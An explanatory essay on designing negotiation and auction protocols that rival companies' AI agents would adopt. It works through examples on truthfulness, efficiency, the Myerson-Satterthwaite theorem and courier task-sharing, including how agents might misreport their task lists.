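# Designing Interaction Protocols That Competing Companies' AI Agents Will Adopt

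## What is being designed, and for whom

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks such as buying, selling, booking, scheduling or bargaining for a person or company with little supervision. When two companies' agents deal with each other, some set of rules determines who may make an offer, when an offer becomes binding and what happens if the talks fail, even if nobody chose those rules carefully. A public set of such rules is called an interaction protocol. Designing one for competitors is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested parties will produce a desired outcome.

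In 1994, the computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin described a situation in which engineers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony meet to choose a protocol. Their firms all plan to sell pocket computers that keep a person's diary, and the diary programs will have to arrange appointments with one another. One engineer wants a protocol that produces agreements fast, even if they aren't the best possible. The engineer from IBM worries more about agents that manipulate other agents, and someone else wants the highest average benefit. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) adds that theorists can give the engineers a list of candidate protocols with proven properties. One protocol might reach the best total result but leave a single agent very badly off, while another might narrow the gap between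 agents but leave everyone slightly worse off. The engineers weigh these properties and pick a protocol, and each firm then builds its own agent.

That last step is the difficult one. Inside one company, an engineer who finds a good rule can write it into every agent. Zlotkin and Rosenschein contrast their problem with research on "social laws" for machines, which assumes this kind of control, with agents that obey because their common maker built them to. Among rivals, such a rule lasts only until one firm notices that it would do better by breaking it.

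### Shared rules, private plans

The protocol says which moves are allowed, what counts as an agreement and what follows from each outcome. A strategy is the private plan by which one agent chooses its moves under the protocol. In chess, the protocol is the rules for moving the pieces and the strategy is whatever a player has in mind when moving one. The company that builds an agent and chooses its strategy is the agent's designer, and the people around the table are protocol designers. (The same engineer may of course be both, on different days.)

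Protocol designers cannot control the strategies that companies give their agents. Zlotkin and Rosenschein say that agent designers are free to build their agents as they see fit, and that any attempt to compel them would probably fail. Those at the meeting can instead publish a recommended strategy with the protocol and prove that no company gains by replacing it with another. A company then adopts the strategy because it has checked the proof, without relying on the other firms' good intentions.

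Companies play one game when they choose their agents, and the agents play a second when they interact. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *Rules of Encounter* (1994) covers both levels, the society of designers and the artificial society of machines that results from their choices. In economics, Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) sketches the same structure as a "preference selection game" in which people first choose their agents' goals and the agents then bargain over a surplus. Hadfield and Koh warn that free choice of goals could set off a race to the bottom in which the bargaining destroys the surplus.

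A company that uses language models can choose its agent just by choosing a prompt. In *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025), each side's strategy is the prompt it writes for a fixed model, which then produces the moves. A company may also choose between models. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) play five classic games against one another. In one of them, Chicken, each side either dares or gives way, and both do worst if both dare. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite model dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. A company that switched from the 8-billion to the 3-billion version to save money would also change its strategy, perhaps without knowing it.

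People writing a protocol cannot judge it by watching how today's agents behave under it, because the protocol will change which agents companies send. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) accounts for this. For each possible set of market rules, it works out which of the available AI agents two parties would pick if each expected the other to pick well. A regulator then chooses the rules that score highest on fairness given those picks.

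### A game that goes wrong

Suppose companies A and B each hold delivery data that the other could use. A company cooperates by sending accurate data and defects by sending nothing useful. Each company's payoff, meaning what the outcome is worth to it, is 1 if both defect. Sending accurate data lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

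| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in either case, so A does not need to guess what B will do. A choice that is best whatever the others do is called dominant. The table is symmetric, so defecting is dominant for B as well.

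An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium here. A company that switches from it to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Under mutual cooperation, either company can move from 2 to 3 by defecting, and when only one company cooperates, it can move from 0 to 1 by defecting too.

The 1, 1 outcome is also inefficient. An outcome is efficient if no change can make one party better off without making another worse off, and moving from 1, 1 to 2, 2 helps both. But a protocol designer who requires only efficiency doesn't ensure fairness. The cell with 3 for one company and 0 for the other is also efficient, because any change would leave the company with 3 worse off.

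This situation is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates two ways in which delegation to machines can fail. In a control failure, an agent does not act as its owner wants. In a cooperation failure, every agent serves its owner faithfully and the owners still end up badly off. The paper proves that the second failure can be almost total even when the first is absent. It measures cooperation failure as the average payoff lost at the equilibrium, divided by the distance between every party getting its best conceivable payoff and every party getting its worst. In the table above, the loss is 2 − 1 = 1 and the distance is 3 − 0 = 3, so the agents lose a third of the range. Suppose instead that the payoffs are 100 each for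 mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 101 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim. Defecting is still dominant, so two perfectly loyal and competent agents would both defect every time, and the loss would be 99 out of 101, or 98%.

### Who carries the call

Rosenschein and Zlotkin used long-distance calls to show what a change of protocol can do. At the time, American households chose a long-distance carrier in advance. Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagined a telephone that collects bids from the carriers' computers whenever someone dials and gives the call to the lowest bidder. Suppose MCI can carry the call for 18 cents a minute, AT&T for 20 and Sprint for 23, each including an acceptable profit.

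Under the obvious protocol, the winner receives its own bid, which gives MCI a reason to bid more than 18. If it believes that no rival will bid below 22, it bids 21, hoping to keep the extra 3 cents. But if AT&T bids 20, AT&T gets the call even though MCI could have carried it at the lowest cost. Carriers make more money when they guess better, so each will pay programmers to model its rivals, find out which of their switching stations are down and study their quarterly profits, though none of this work makes calls cheaper to carry.

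With a one-line change to the protocol, the lowest bidder still wins but receives the second-lowest bid. The economist William Vickrey devised this rule, which works because a carrier's own bid now decides only whether it wins, while another carrier's bid sets the payment. If AT&T bids 20, MCI, whose cost is 18, can bid 15, 18 or 19 and will receive 20 in each case. If MCI bids 21, it loses the call and gives up a gain of 2 cents a minute. If AT&T, whose cost is 20, bids 17 to beat MCI's 18, it wins but receives 18 and loses 2 cents a minute.

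The same argument holds for other numbers. Let c be a carrier's true cost and r the lowest bid among its rivals. A carrier that wins earns r − c, and a bid of c wins when this is positive and loses when it is negative. No other bid does better for any value of r, so bidding the true cost is a dominant strategy, and the carrier gains nothing from information about r. A protocol is truthful if no agent gains by misreporting its private information, and this auction is about the simplest example.

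The caller pays 20 cents, though the cheapest carrier would have accepted 18. Rosenschein and Zlotkin treat the extra 2 cents as the price of honest bidding and expect it to shrink as more carriers join. Even with three carriers, 2 cents probably overstates the caller's loss, because nobody would have bid 18 under the first protocol. If MCI had guessed its rivals' bids perfectly, it would have bid just under 20. More seriously, the proof covers only carriers acting alone. If AT&T secretly agreed not to bid, MCI would receive 23 cents, paid by the caller, who was not represented at the meeting.

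Experiments with language-model agents give some support to the idea that a truthful protocol makes the choice of agent matter less. One of the five games Mammadli and colleagues ran was the buyers' version of Vickrey's auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The 3-billion-parameter Granite model, which always bid its true value, scored highest, and all ten models scored between 69 and 74 out of 100. In Cournot competition, where two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, the same models scored between 8 and 49. A firm could therefore use the cheapest of these models in the auction, but in the Cournot market it would want to compare them carefully and consider which one its competitor was using.

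The comparison is only suggestive. The researchers scaled the scores separately for each game, so a five-point gap in one game is not equivalent to a five-point gap in another. The scores also bunched together in Colonel Blotto, a contest over battlefields in which one side's gain is the other's loss, even though it is not a truthful protocol. The largest of the ten models had 70 billion parameters, well short of the strongest systems now in use.

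### What rules can change

Both telephone protocols give the call to the lowest bidder and differ only in the payment. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) calls the part that picks the outcome the decision rule, and the part that assigns payments, rewards or penalties the transfer rule. The protocol designer controls only these two rules, not the agents' private information or actions.

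The same method works on the payoff table. Suppose each defection incurs a charge of 1.5 and, for now, that every defection is detected. A lone defector then gets 1.5 instead of the 2 it would have got by cooperating, and under mutual defection each company gets −0.5 instead of the 0 it would have got by switching to cooperation. Cooperating is now the dominant choice, although neither agent has changed. An agent built to earn as much as possible for its company still does so, and it will defect wherever the charge does not apply. The whole approach is limited in this way because it changes what is profitable but not what the agents value, much as a tax on pollution (a comparison Zlotkin and Rosenschein draw themselves) does not change how a factory owner feels about rivers.

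In 1994, Zlotkin and Rosenschein could assume a program with a fixed strategy and an explicit measure of success. With agents built on language models, Hadfield and Koh point out, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Such an agent might ignore a charge, but the company that has to pay won't, and it can rewrite the agent's prompt or buy a different model. Incentives for agents of this kind therefore probably work mainly by influencing the companies.

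That is also why training agents to be kind is not enough. If each company in the table chooses between an agent that always cooperates and one that always defects, it earns 1 more with the defector, whichever agent its rival sends. A firm that judges its agents by results will notice the difference and can act on it because, as Hadfield and Koh note, firms can fine-tune the models they buy to change their behaviour. Competition does not always favour defectors. Hadfield and Koh allow that some agents may work best with others of their own type and so, like telephones, become more valuable as they spread. But they also expect that some types may do well by exploiting others. In a social dilemma the kind agent is the one exploited, so its maker can keep it kind only as long as customers are willing to lose money by using it.

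## Describing the interaction and choosing what the protocol must guarantee

Before the engineers at the standards meeting can compare protocols, they have to agree on what their agents will be doing. Zlotkin and Rosenschein split the work into three steps. The companies define the domain, which is the environment in which the agents act, then choose a protocol for it, and finally consider which strategy to recommend. The definition matters because a proof about a protocol holds only for the domain it was written for.

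A definition has to answer six questions. The answers below are for two courier companies that collect parcels from the same depot, a business version of one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's standard examples.

1. Who are the parties? Two couriers, each with one agent. The people waiting for parcels have no agent.
2. What can each party do, and at what cost? It can drive anywhere in the city with any number of parcels, and it must return to the depot. Its cost is the distance driven.
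3. What does each party know privately? Its own list of parcels.
4. What counts as a deal? Any division of all the parcels between the two couriers. The companies must also decide whether a deal may include a coin toss.
5. How does each party value a deal? It subtracts the distance it would drive under the deal from the distance it would drive alone. If courier A would drive 8 miles alone and 5 under the deal, the deal is worth 3 miles to A.
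6. What happens without a deal? Each courier delivers its own parcels, so the outside option is worth 0.

Small changes in these answers matter. Suppose one parcel is going a mile east of the depot and another a mile west. If couriers must return to the depot, each delivery takes 2 miles, and a courier who delivers both parcels drives 4. If couriers can go home from their last stop, each delivery takes 1 mile, but a courier who delivers both drives 3, more than the 2 miles that separate couriers would drive in total. Some of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's proofs assume that combining deliveries never increases the total distance, and they point out that dropping the return to the depot is enough to break this assumption.

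The companies should also write down their assumptions. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that agents keep their public commitments, that agents do not pay each other, that either agent could do any job at the same cost, and that no negotiation affects a later one. The last assumption does not hold for rivals that trade every week.

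### Tasks, states and worths

Zlotkin and Rosenschein sort domains into three classes. In a task-oriented domain, each agent has a list of jobs that it could complete alone, and no agent's actions interfere with another's. Their example is two neighbours who drive their children to school. If they can't agree on a carpool, each is as well off as if the other didn't exist, so negotiation can only help.

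In a state-oriented domain, each agent wants the world to end up in one of a set of acceptable states, and its actions have side effects that can obstruct other agents or accidentally help them. A couple with one car can face both situations. On a weekday, if one of them drives to work, the other has to get there another way. At the weekend, the husband wants the garage empty for carpentry and his wife wants to drive to a baseball game, so her trip also gives him the space he needs.

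In a worth-oriented domain, agents rate states by degree, while in a state-oriented domain a state either meets a goal or doesn't. In Tileworld, a test environment for AI programs, agents push tiles into holes of different values. An agent that can't fill all its holes may settle for the most valuable ones, which leaves more room for compromise.

Each class contains the one before it, so a protocol for worth-oriented domains also covers the simpler cases. But a protocol that works for task-oriented domains may fail once actions have side effects, and many business dealings probably reach that point without anyone noticing. For example, two couriers that swap parcels are in a task-oriented domain until both need the same loading bay at nine o'clock.

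An agent can sometimes gain by hiding its goals. A courier that hides a parcel still has to deliver it, because its rival doesn't know the parcel exists, and this limits what the courier can gain. But when actions have side effects, a rival may achieve the hidden goal by accident. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give an example with two robots that rearrange blocks. Either robot would need 8 moves to reach its goal alone, but together they can satisfy both goals in 8. If both are honest, each makes 4 moves on average and saves 4. If one robot instead claims a looser goal that it could reach alone in 2 moves, it would reject any deal that gave it more than 2, so the other robot makes the remaining 6. The final arrangement still satisfies the liar's real goal, so the liar saves 6 moves and the honest robot saves 2. Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not construct a truthful protocol for state-oriented domains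 in which goals are private.

### The guarantees and their tests

Once the companies have described the domain, they can decide what to demand of a protocol.

| Guarantee | What it requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | No other possible outcome is better for one party and no worse for the rest | Compare each outcome that the protocol produces with every other feasible outcome |
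| Stability | No company gains by replacing the recommended strategy while the others keep to it | Hold the other strategies fixed and look for the most profitable replacement |
| Truthfulness | No agent gains by misreporting its private information | For every true value, compare an honest report with every false one |
| Participation condition | Every party expects at least its outside option | Test the party with least to gain, such as the buyer who values the goods least |
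| No outside subsidy | The parties' own payments cover everything paid out | Add up the payments in every outcome |
| Simplicity | Agents need little computation and few messages | Count both in the longest negotiation that the rules allow |
| No central decision-maker | No single machine decides for everyone | Switch off each machine in turn and see whether the others can still reach agreements |
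| Symmetry | Irrelevant facts, such as who made an agent, do not affect the result | Swap the companies' names and see whether anything else changes |

The most efficient plan sometimes divides work unfairly, but a coin toss can fix this. Suppose two agents can reach their goals by a plan with jobs costing 6 and 3, or by another with two jobs costing 5 each. The unequal plan costs less in total. If the agents toss a coin to assign its jobs, each has an expected cost of 4.5, so both prefer it to the equal plan. This works only if each job costs the same whichever company does it.

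A protocol can offer a stronger or weaker guarantee of truthfulness. The telephone auction offered the stronger one, because an honest bid was best whatever the rivals bid. The weaker one requires only that honesty is best on average if the other parties are honest too. Designers can achieve the weaker guarantee more often, but it depends on what each company believes about its rivals.

A protocol can also fail the payments test by collecting too much. Zlotkin and Rosenschein mention the Clarke tax, a voting procedure that gives agents a reason to vote honestly but requires some of them to make payments that are lost to the group.

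### Social laws

Social laws are rules that agents follow because they are built to. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind a planned Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Every programmer obeys the laws and can assume that the others do too. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, the robots avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate.

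Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out traffic laws for robots on a square grid. Under the strictest, every robot follows the same winding circuit through all the points. This prevents collisions even if the robots can't see each other, but on a 10-by-10 grid a robot might need 99 moves to reach the point just behind it. A looser law, for robots that can sense others one step away, sets up one-way lanes and gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first. Robots can then plan routes close to the shortest ones. Both laws prevent collisions only if all the programmers comply.

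Keeping right on a busy path probably needs no enforcement, because a robot that strays to the left will crash. But a robot that finds a one-way lane empty could save time by going the wrong way down it. A complaint might be enough to stop this among colleagues in one department, but a company whose delivery robots arrive sooner than its rival's has a strong reason to continue.

In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) asked which laws an agent would have no reason to break. He studied cautious agents, which judge each action by its worst possible result. For them, a law is stable only if, when the other agent obeys, no forbidden action guarantees an agent more than obeying does. Some encounters have a stable law only if the law leaves agents a choice of actions, since an agent that knows exactly what its rival will do can sometimes exploit it. Other encounters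 have no stable law, and finding one where it exists is computationally intractable in general. The data-sharing game from the previous section has a stable law, but that law requires both companies to defect.

### Guarantees that conflict

Protocol designers can't always have everything in the table. Zlotkin and Rosenschein found a conflict between stability and efficiency when agents know each other's goals but not how much those goals are worth. Suppose that companies A and B can reach both their goals through a joint plan with two jobs, which cost 6 and 4. Either company could reach its goal alone for 8, but A's goal is worth only 6 to A and B's is worth only 7 to B, so neither would act alone. Together, they would gain 13 − 10 = 3.

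Each company declares what its goal is worth, and the protocol must specify what happens if both declarations are below 8. Under what Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the strict protocol, the agents make no deal and lose the possible gain of 3. Under the tolerant protocol, they divide the declared gain equally, using a weighted coin to decide who does which job. If both are honest, each gains 1.5. But if B declares 4 instead of 7, the declared gain is zero, so A does the job that costs 6, and B does the one that costs 4 and keeps the whole 3. If A also understates its value, the declarations add up to less than 10 and the deal fails. The tolerant protocol is therefore more efficient but less stable. In practice it may be more stable than this example suggests, because B can't lie safely without knowing what the goal is worth to A.

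Better engineering cannot resolve some conflicts between guarantees. Vickrey showed that no protocol for trade can make honesty a dominant strategy, always produce an efficient outcome and need no subsidy. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet settled for the weaker kind of truthfulness and achieved efficiency without a subsidy, but a trader that knew its own value might expect to lose by taking part. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no protocol can combine even this weaker truthfulness with efficiency, no subsidy and a guarantee that no trader expects to lose by taking part.

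Their theorem concerns one seller with a single indivisible object and one buyer. Its assumptions are:

- Each side knows what the object is worth to itself and treats the other's value as a random draw, independent of its own.
- Each value can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both sides care only about their average gain, and the object's value to them doesn't depend on how much money they have.
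- Nobody outside the trade contributes money.

Under these assumptions, no protocol can simultaneously be truthful, give each side a non-negative expected gain however much that side values the object, and transfer the object exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The theorem also covers protocols in which nobody reports a value, such as several rounds of haggling. For any equilibrium of a bargaining game, a coordinator could ask both sides for their true values, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and impose the result. A trader that gained by lying to the coordinator would also have gained by acting on a false value in the original game, so the original strategies wouldn't have been an equilibrium. By this argument, which economists call the revelation principle, any limit on truthful protocols also applies to the equilibria of all other protocols.

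The impossibility result depends on values having continuous ranges. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, with equal chances. A fixed price of 2 is fully efficient here, because both sides accept only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, which is the only case in which trade helps. But if there is even a small chance of every value in between, full efficiency is again impossible.

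### One buyer, one seller

Suppose one company's agent wants to sell an hour of computing time to another's. The seller's value s and the buyer's value v are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An efficient protocol produces a trade whenever v is greater than s. This happens half the time, and the gap between the values averages 1/3 when it does, so the expected gain is 1/6 per meeting.

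The protocol can make the traders honest by separating each side's payment from its own report, as the telephone auction does. When they trade, the buyer pays the seller's report, s, and the seller receives the buyer's report, v. If s is 0.3 and v is 0.7, somebody else has to supply the missing 0.4. This shortfall always equals the gain from the trade, so the expected subsidy is 1/6, the entire expected gain.

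No payment rule can reduce the shortfall. A buyer can pretend that its value is slightly lower and trade on the terms meant for that lower value, while receiving something worth slightly more. To remove this temptation, the protocol must make the buyer's expected gain rise with its value v at a rate equal to its chance of trading. Under efficient trade that chance is v, the probability that s is lower. A buyer with a value of 0 must not lose, so a buyer with value v must expect at least v²/2, which averages 1/6. By the same argument, a seller must expect at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together the traders need an average of at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, which leaves a shortfall of at least 1/6.

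Without a subsidy, they could use a split-the-difference auction, which Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.7, the seller asks for 0.45, the buyer offers 0.55, and they trade at 0.50. But if the values are 0.4 and 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though trading would have gained them 0.2 in total.

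In this equilibrium, they trade only when v exceeds s by at least 1/4. The gap g between the two values has density 1 − g, so the expected gain is the integral of g(1 − g) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of the possible 1/6. The auction loses the 44% of worthwhile trades with the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, for these values, no equilibrium of any other bargaining game gives a higher expected gain if both sides are free to refuse and nobody subsidises them.

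### Which guarantee to give up

Giving up truthfulness does not help, because by the revelation principle a protocol in which both sides exaggerate can achieve no more in equilibrium than an honest one. If the companies built agents that always named their true values in the split-the-difference auction, the agents would together collect the full 1/6. But a buyer with true value v, facing an honest seller, earns v²/4 on average if it offers v and v²/3 if it offers two-thirds of v. If buyers underbid this way, the honest seller's expected gain falls from 1/12 to 1/27.

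If the companies accept a subsidy, its funder would spend exactly as much as the traders gain in the uniform case, so the subsidy makes sense only if trade also benefits other people.

Giving up the participation condition could work if companies commit before they learn their values. Suppose that they use the subsidised payment rule and cover the average shortfall by each paying a fee of 1/12 before every meeting. A buyer that already knows its value is below about 0.41 would expect to lose, as would a seller with a value above about 0.59. But before they learn their values, both expect a net gain of 1/12. Companies could sign up for a long series of trades in advance, but they would need some way to hold each other to the agreement whenever a trade looked unattractive.

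Rivals that can walk away at any time are most likely to give up some efficiency. The trades lost in the split-the-difference auction are between companies with little to gain from each other. A fixed price of 1/2 is simpler and makes honesty a dominant strategy, but trade happens only when s is below 1/2 and v is above it. The expected gain falls to 1/8, or 75% of the maximum, and a seller with s = 0.6 can't trade even with a buyer with v = 1.

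The loss is larger if the companies leave the rules to a profit-seeking intermediary. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the most profitable protocol for a broker that controls all trade between the two sides. It allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which cuts the expected gain to 1/12, half of what is possible. The broker keeps half of that 1/12. A platform that ran a market for agents on these terms would cost the companies more in lost trades than it made in profit.

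## Choosing negotiation rules under which lying does not pay

Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders keep secret what an object is worth to them. Two couriers that swap parcels have a simpler secret, each courier's own list of addresses, and anyone with a map can work out how far a courier must drive to serve a given list. Zlotkin and Rosenschein asked when a company in this position would do best to build an agent that declares its true list. The answer depends on how the driving distances for different jobs combine and on the kinds of deal the protocol allows.

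### Deals and gains

Zlotkin and Rosenschein define a task-oriented domain by the possible tasks, the agents, and a cost function c. For any set of tasks X, c(X) is one agent's cost of completing every task in X. The empty set has cost zero, adding a task never lowers the cost, and the function is the same for every agent. For the couriers, c(X) is the length of the shortest round trip from the depot that visits every address in X.

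Agent 1 starts with the task list T₁ and agent 2 with T₂. A deal replaces these with new lists, D₁ and D₂, that together contain every task in T₁ and T₂. As before, each agent's gain is the cost it saves, which is c(T₁) − c(D₁) for agent 1 and c(T₂) − c(D₂) for agent 2. If they don't agree, both gain 0.

### Who concedes next

People often bargain by starting far apart and moving closer. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, turned this habit into a set of rules, the monotonic concession protocol. In each round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. After the first round, each agent may either repeat its last proposal or make one that is better for the other side. The agents reach a deal when one agent's proposal gives the other at least as much as the other's own proposal would. If neither concedes in a round,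 the talks fail. The talks always end because the number of possible deals is finite and agents cannot withdraw concessions.

These rules leave open which agent should concede. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that it should be the one with more to lose from a breakdown. He measured an agent's willingness to risk a breakdown as

(gain from its own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) ÷ gain from its own proposal.

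An agent with a figure near 1 would get almost nothing from the other agent's proposal, so it loses little by holding out. The agent with the lower figure concedes just enough that the other must concede next. If the figures are equal, both concede.

Suppose there are five possible deals, which give agents 1 and 2 gains of (10, 1), (8, 3), (6, 5), (3, 7) and (1, 8). Each agent first proposes the deal that gives it the largest gain.

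| Round | Agent 1 proposes | Agent 2 proposes | Agent 1's risk | Agent 2's risk | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 1 | 1, 8 | 0.90 | 0.88 | Agent 2 |
| 2 | 10, 1 | 3, 7 | 0.70 | 0.86 | Agent 1 |
| 3 | 8, 3 | 3, 7 | 0.63 | 0.57 | Agent 2 |
| 4 | 8, 3 | 6, 5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Agent 1 |

In round 5 both agents propose (6, 5). If you multiply the two gains in each deal, this one has the highest product, 30.

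Zeuthen's rule always leads to the deal with the largest product of the two agents' gains. Suppose agent 1's proposal gives the two agents gains of a₁ and a₂, and agent 2's gives them b₁ and b₂. Agent 1's risk is 1 − b₁/a₁ and agent 2's is 1 − a₂/b₂. Agent 1 has the lower risk exactly when b₁/a₁ > a₂/b₂, which is equivalent to a₁a₂ < b₁b₂. The agent with the lower risk concedes. Endriss (2006) explains in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* that this is always the agent whose proposal has the smaller product of gains, and that the concessions stop only at the largest product.

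John Nash arrived at the same solution by listing the requirements a fair settlement should meet. It should be efficient and meet the participation condition. Two sides in identical positions should gain equally. The result should not depend on the units each side uses to measure its gains, or on the presence of options that nobody would have picked. Nash proved that, when the possible deals form a continuous range, only the deal with the largest product meets all these requirements. The requirement about units has some practical value for rival companies, because if one of them switches from reporting its savings in dollars to cents, this may change which deal has the largest sum but not which has the largest product.

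Zeuthen's rule is not quite stable. Suppose both couriers have a parcel for the same address and only need to settle which of them makes the trip. Their risks are equal, so both concede and a coin toss decides. If one company built its agent to hold out instead, its rival would make the trip every time, as long as the rival kept to the rule. If both companies did this, the talks would fail. Zlotkin and Rosenschein restored stability by having agents decide at random whether to concede at the last step, but then both agents will sometimes hold out and lose the deal.

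Endriss describes a simpler protocol that avoids the problem. Each agent makes a single proposal, and the proposal with the larger product wins, with a coin toss for ties. An agent can do no better than to propose its favourite among the deals with the largest product. This protocol is probably the better choice for machines, because each agent sends only one message and gains nothing by holding out. Endriss still studies the longer protocol because it resembles the way people negotiate.

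### The hidden parcel

Under either protocol, an agent has to calculate its rival's gains, which requires knowing the rival's list. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore add a step before the bargaining where both agents declare their lists at the same time. The agents then negotiate as if both lists were true.

Suppose a ring road passes the depot and seven stops, each 1 unit from the next. Agent 1 has parcels for stops 1 and 5, and agent 2 has a parcel for stop 4, opposite the depot. Working alone, each would drive 8 units. But a single trip around the ring serves all three stops, so honest agents toss a coin to decide who drives it, and each expects to drive 4 units.

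Now suppose agent 1 hides its parcel for stop 1 and declares only stop 5, a round trip of 6 units. It can now refuse to drive the whole ring, because that takes 8 units, more than the 6 it claims to need on its own. The only deal left that wastes nothing is for agent 2 to deliver to stops 4 and 5 while agent 1 supposedly stays at the depot. Agent 1 then secretly drives to stop 1 and back, which takes 2 units. The lie cuts its expected driving from 4 units to 2, while agent 2 drives 8, as it would with no deal.

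The lie works because the agents can divide the parcels in only a few ways, and agent 1's false list rules out all but the one it prefers. Zlotkin and Rosenschein fixed this with lotteries. In an all-or-nothing deal, a lottery picks one agent to carry out every declared task, and the agents bargain over p, the probability that agent 1 is picked.

Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the two declared lists, and let C be the cost of the combined list. Whoever does the work, it costs C, so the two gains always add up to S = c₁ + c₂ − C. If agent 1 gains g, the product is g(S − g), which is largest when g is half of S. The agents therefore share the saving equally, and this fixes the probability:

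p = 1/2 + (c₁ − c₂)/(2C).

With honest lists, all three costs are 8, p is 1/2 and each agent expects to drive 4 units. If agent 1 hides the parcel, c₁ falls to 6 and p falls to 3/8. With probability 3/8, agent 1 drives the ring and drops off the hidden parcel on the way. With probability 5/8, agent 2 drives the ring and agent 1 makes its private trip of 2 units. Agent 1 therefore expects to drive 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 units, more than the 4 it expects to drive when honest. The lie also raises agent 2's expected driving from 4 units to 5.

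Zlotkin and Rosenschein found that agents who care only about average cost lose nothing by restricting themselves to all-or-nothing deals. Real companies may also care about speed and risk. One courier takes longer to deliver everything than two working at once, and a small firm may dislike a lottery that could leave it with all the work on its busiest day. If the companies meet every morning, the lottery results will roughly even out, but deliveries will still take longer each day.

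### Invented parcels

An agent can also add tasks to its list. An added task is a phantom if the agent cannot produce it when asked. Suppose two roads lead out of the depot, one to a near address 1 unit away and the other to a far address 2 units away, and both agents have parcels for both addresses. Working alone, each would drive 6 units, including the return trips. If the protocol allows lotteries only to break ties, the agents toss a coin for the near address, and each expects to save 3 units.

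Agent 1 now falsely claims to have another parcel, for a village 3 units beyond the near address. Agent 2 will not go there, because the round trip of 8 units is longer than the route for its own list. So agent 1 gets the near road, drives 2 units, turns back and gains 4. Agent 2 gains only 2, and it can't tell that nobody went to the village.

Under an all-or-nothing deal, this lie leaves the liar worse off. Agent 1 has declared a list that costs 12, so p, its probability of doing all the work, rises to 3/4. It now expects to drive 3/4 × 6 = 4.5 units instead of 3. With probability 1/4, agent 2 has to do all the work and exposes the lie by asking for a parcel that doesn't exist. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that, when doing two lists together never costs more than doing them separately, a protocol that allows lotteries gives every phantom parcel some chance of being discovered. A large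 enough penalty will therefore deter agents from declaring phantom parcels.

Penalties of this kind don't deter decoys, which are fake tasks that an agent can produce on demand. For example, a courier might address an empty box to a convenient street and hand it over if its rival gets the delivery.

Suppose another ring road passes the depot and six stops, again 1 unit apart, and a short cut runs from the depot to stop 3, with a single house on it 1 unit from each end. Agent 1 has parcels for stops 3, 4, 5 and 6. Its shortest route takes the short cut and returns along the ring, a distance of 6. Agent 2 has parcels for stops 1 and 2, and its shortest route is 4. One trip around the whole ring is 7, so the saving is 6 + 4 − 7 = 3 and each agent gains 1.5.

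Agent 1 now adds a decoy for the house on the short cut. Its own list still takes 6 units of driving, because it already passes the house. But the combined list now takes 9, since anyone driving the ring must make a 2-unit detour to reach the house. The apparent saving falls to 1, and p falls from 9/14 to 11/18. When agent 1 does the work, it skips the decoy and drives 7, so it really gains 6 − 11/18 × 7, or about 1.72. Agent 2 has to deliver the empty box whenever it does the work, so its gain falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

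An agent with the longer route can often use this trick without seeing its rival's list. In the formula for p, the second term is positive if c₁ is greater than c₂, and it shrinks as C grows. A decoy on agent 1's own route can raise C without raising c₁, so it can only lower the chance that agent 1 does all the work. Agent 1 does need to know that its route is longer than its rival's, but a large courier dealing with a small one usually will.

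### Which lies can pay

Zlotkin and Rosenschein traced these differences to three properties of the cost function, each stricter than the one before.

- Costs are subadditive if combining two lists never costs more than doing them separately: c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y). This holds for any courier that must return to the depot.
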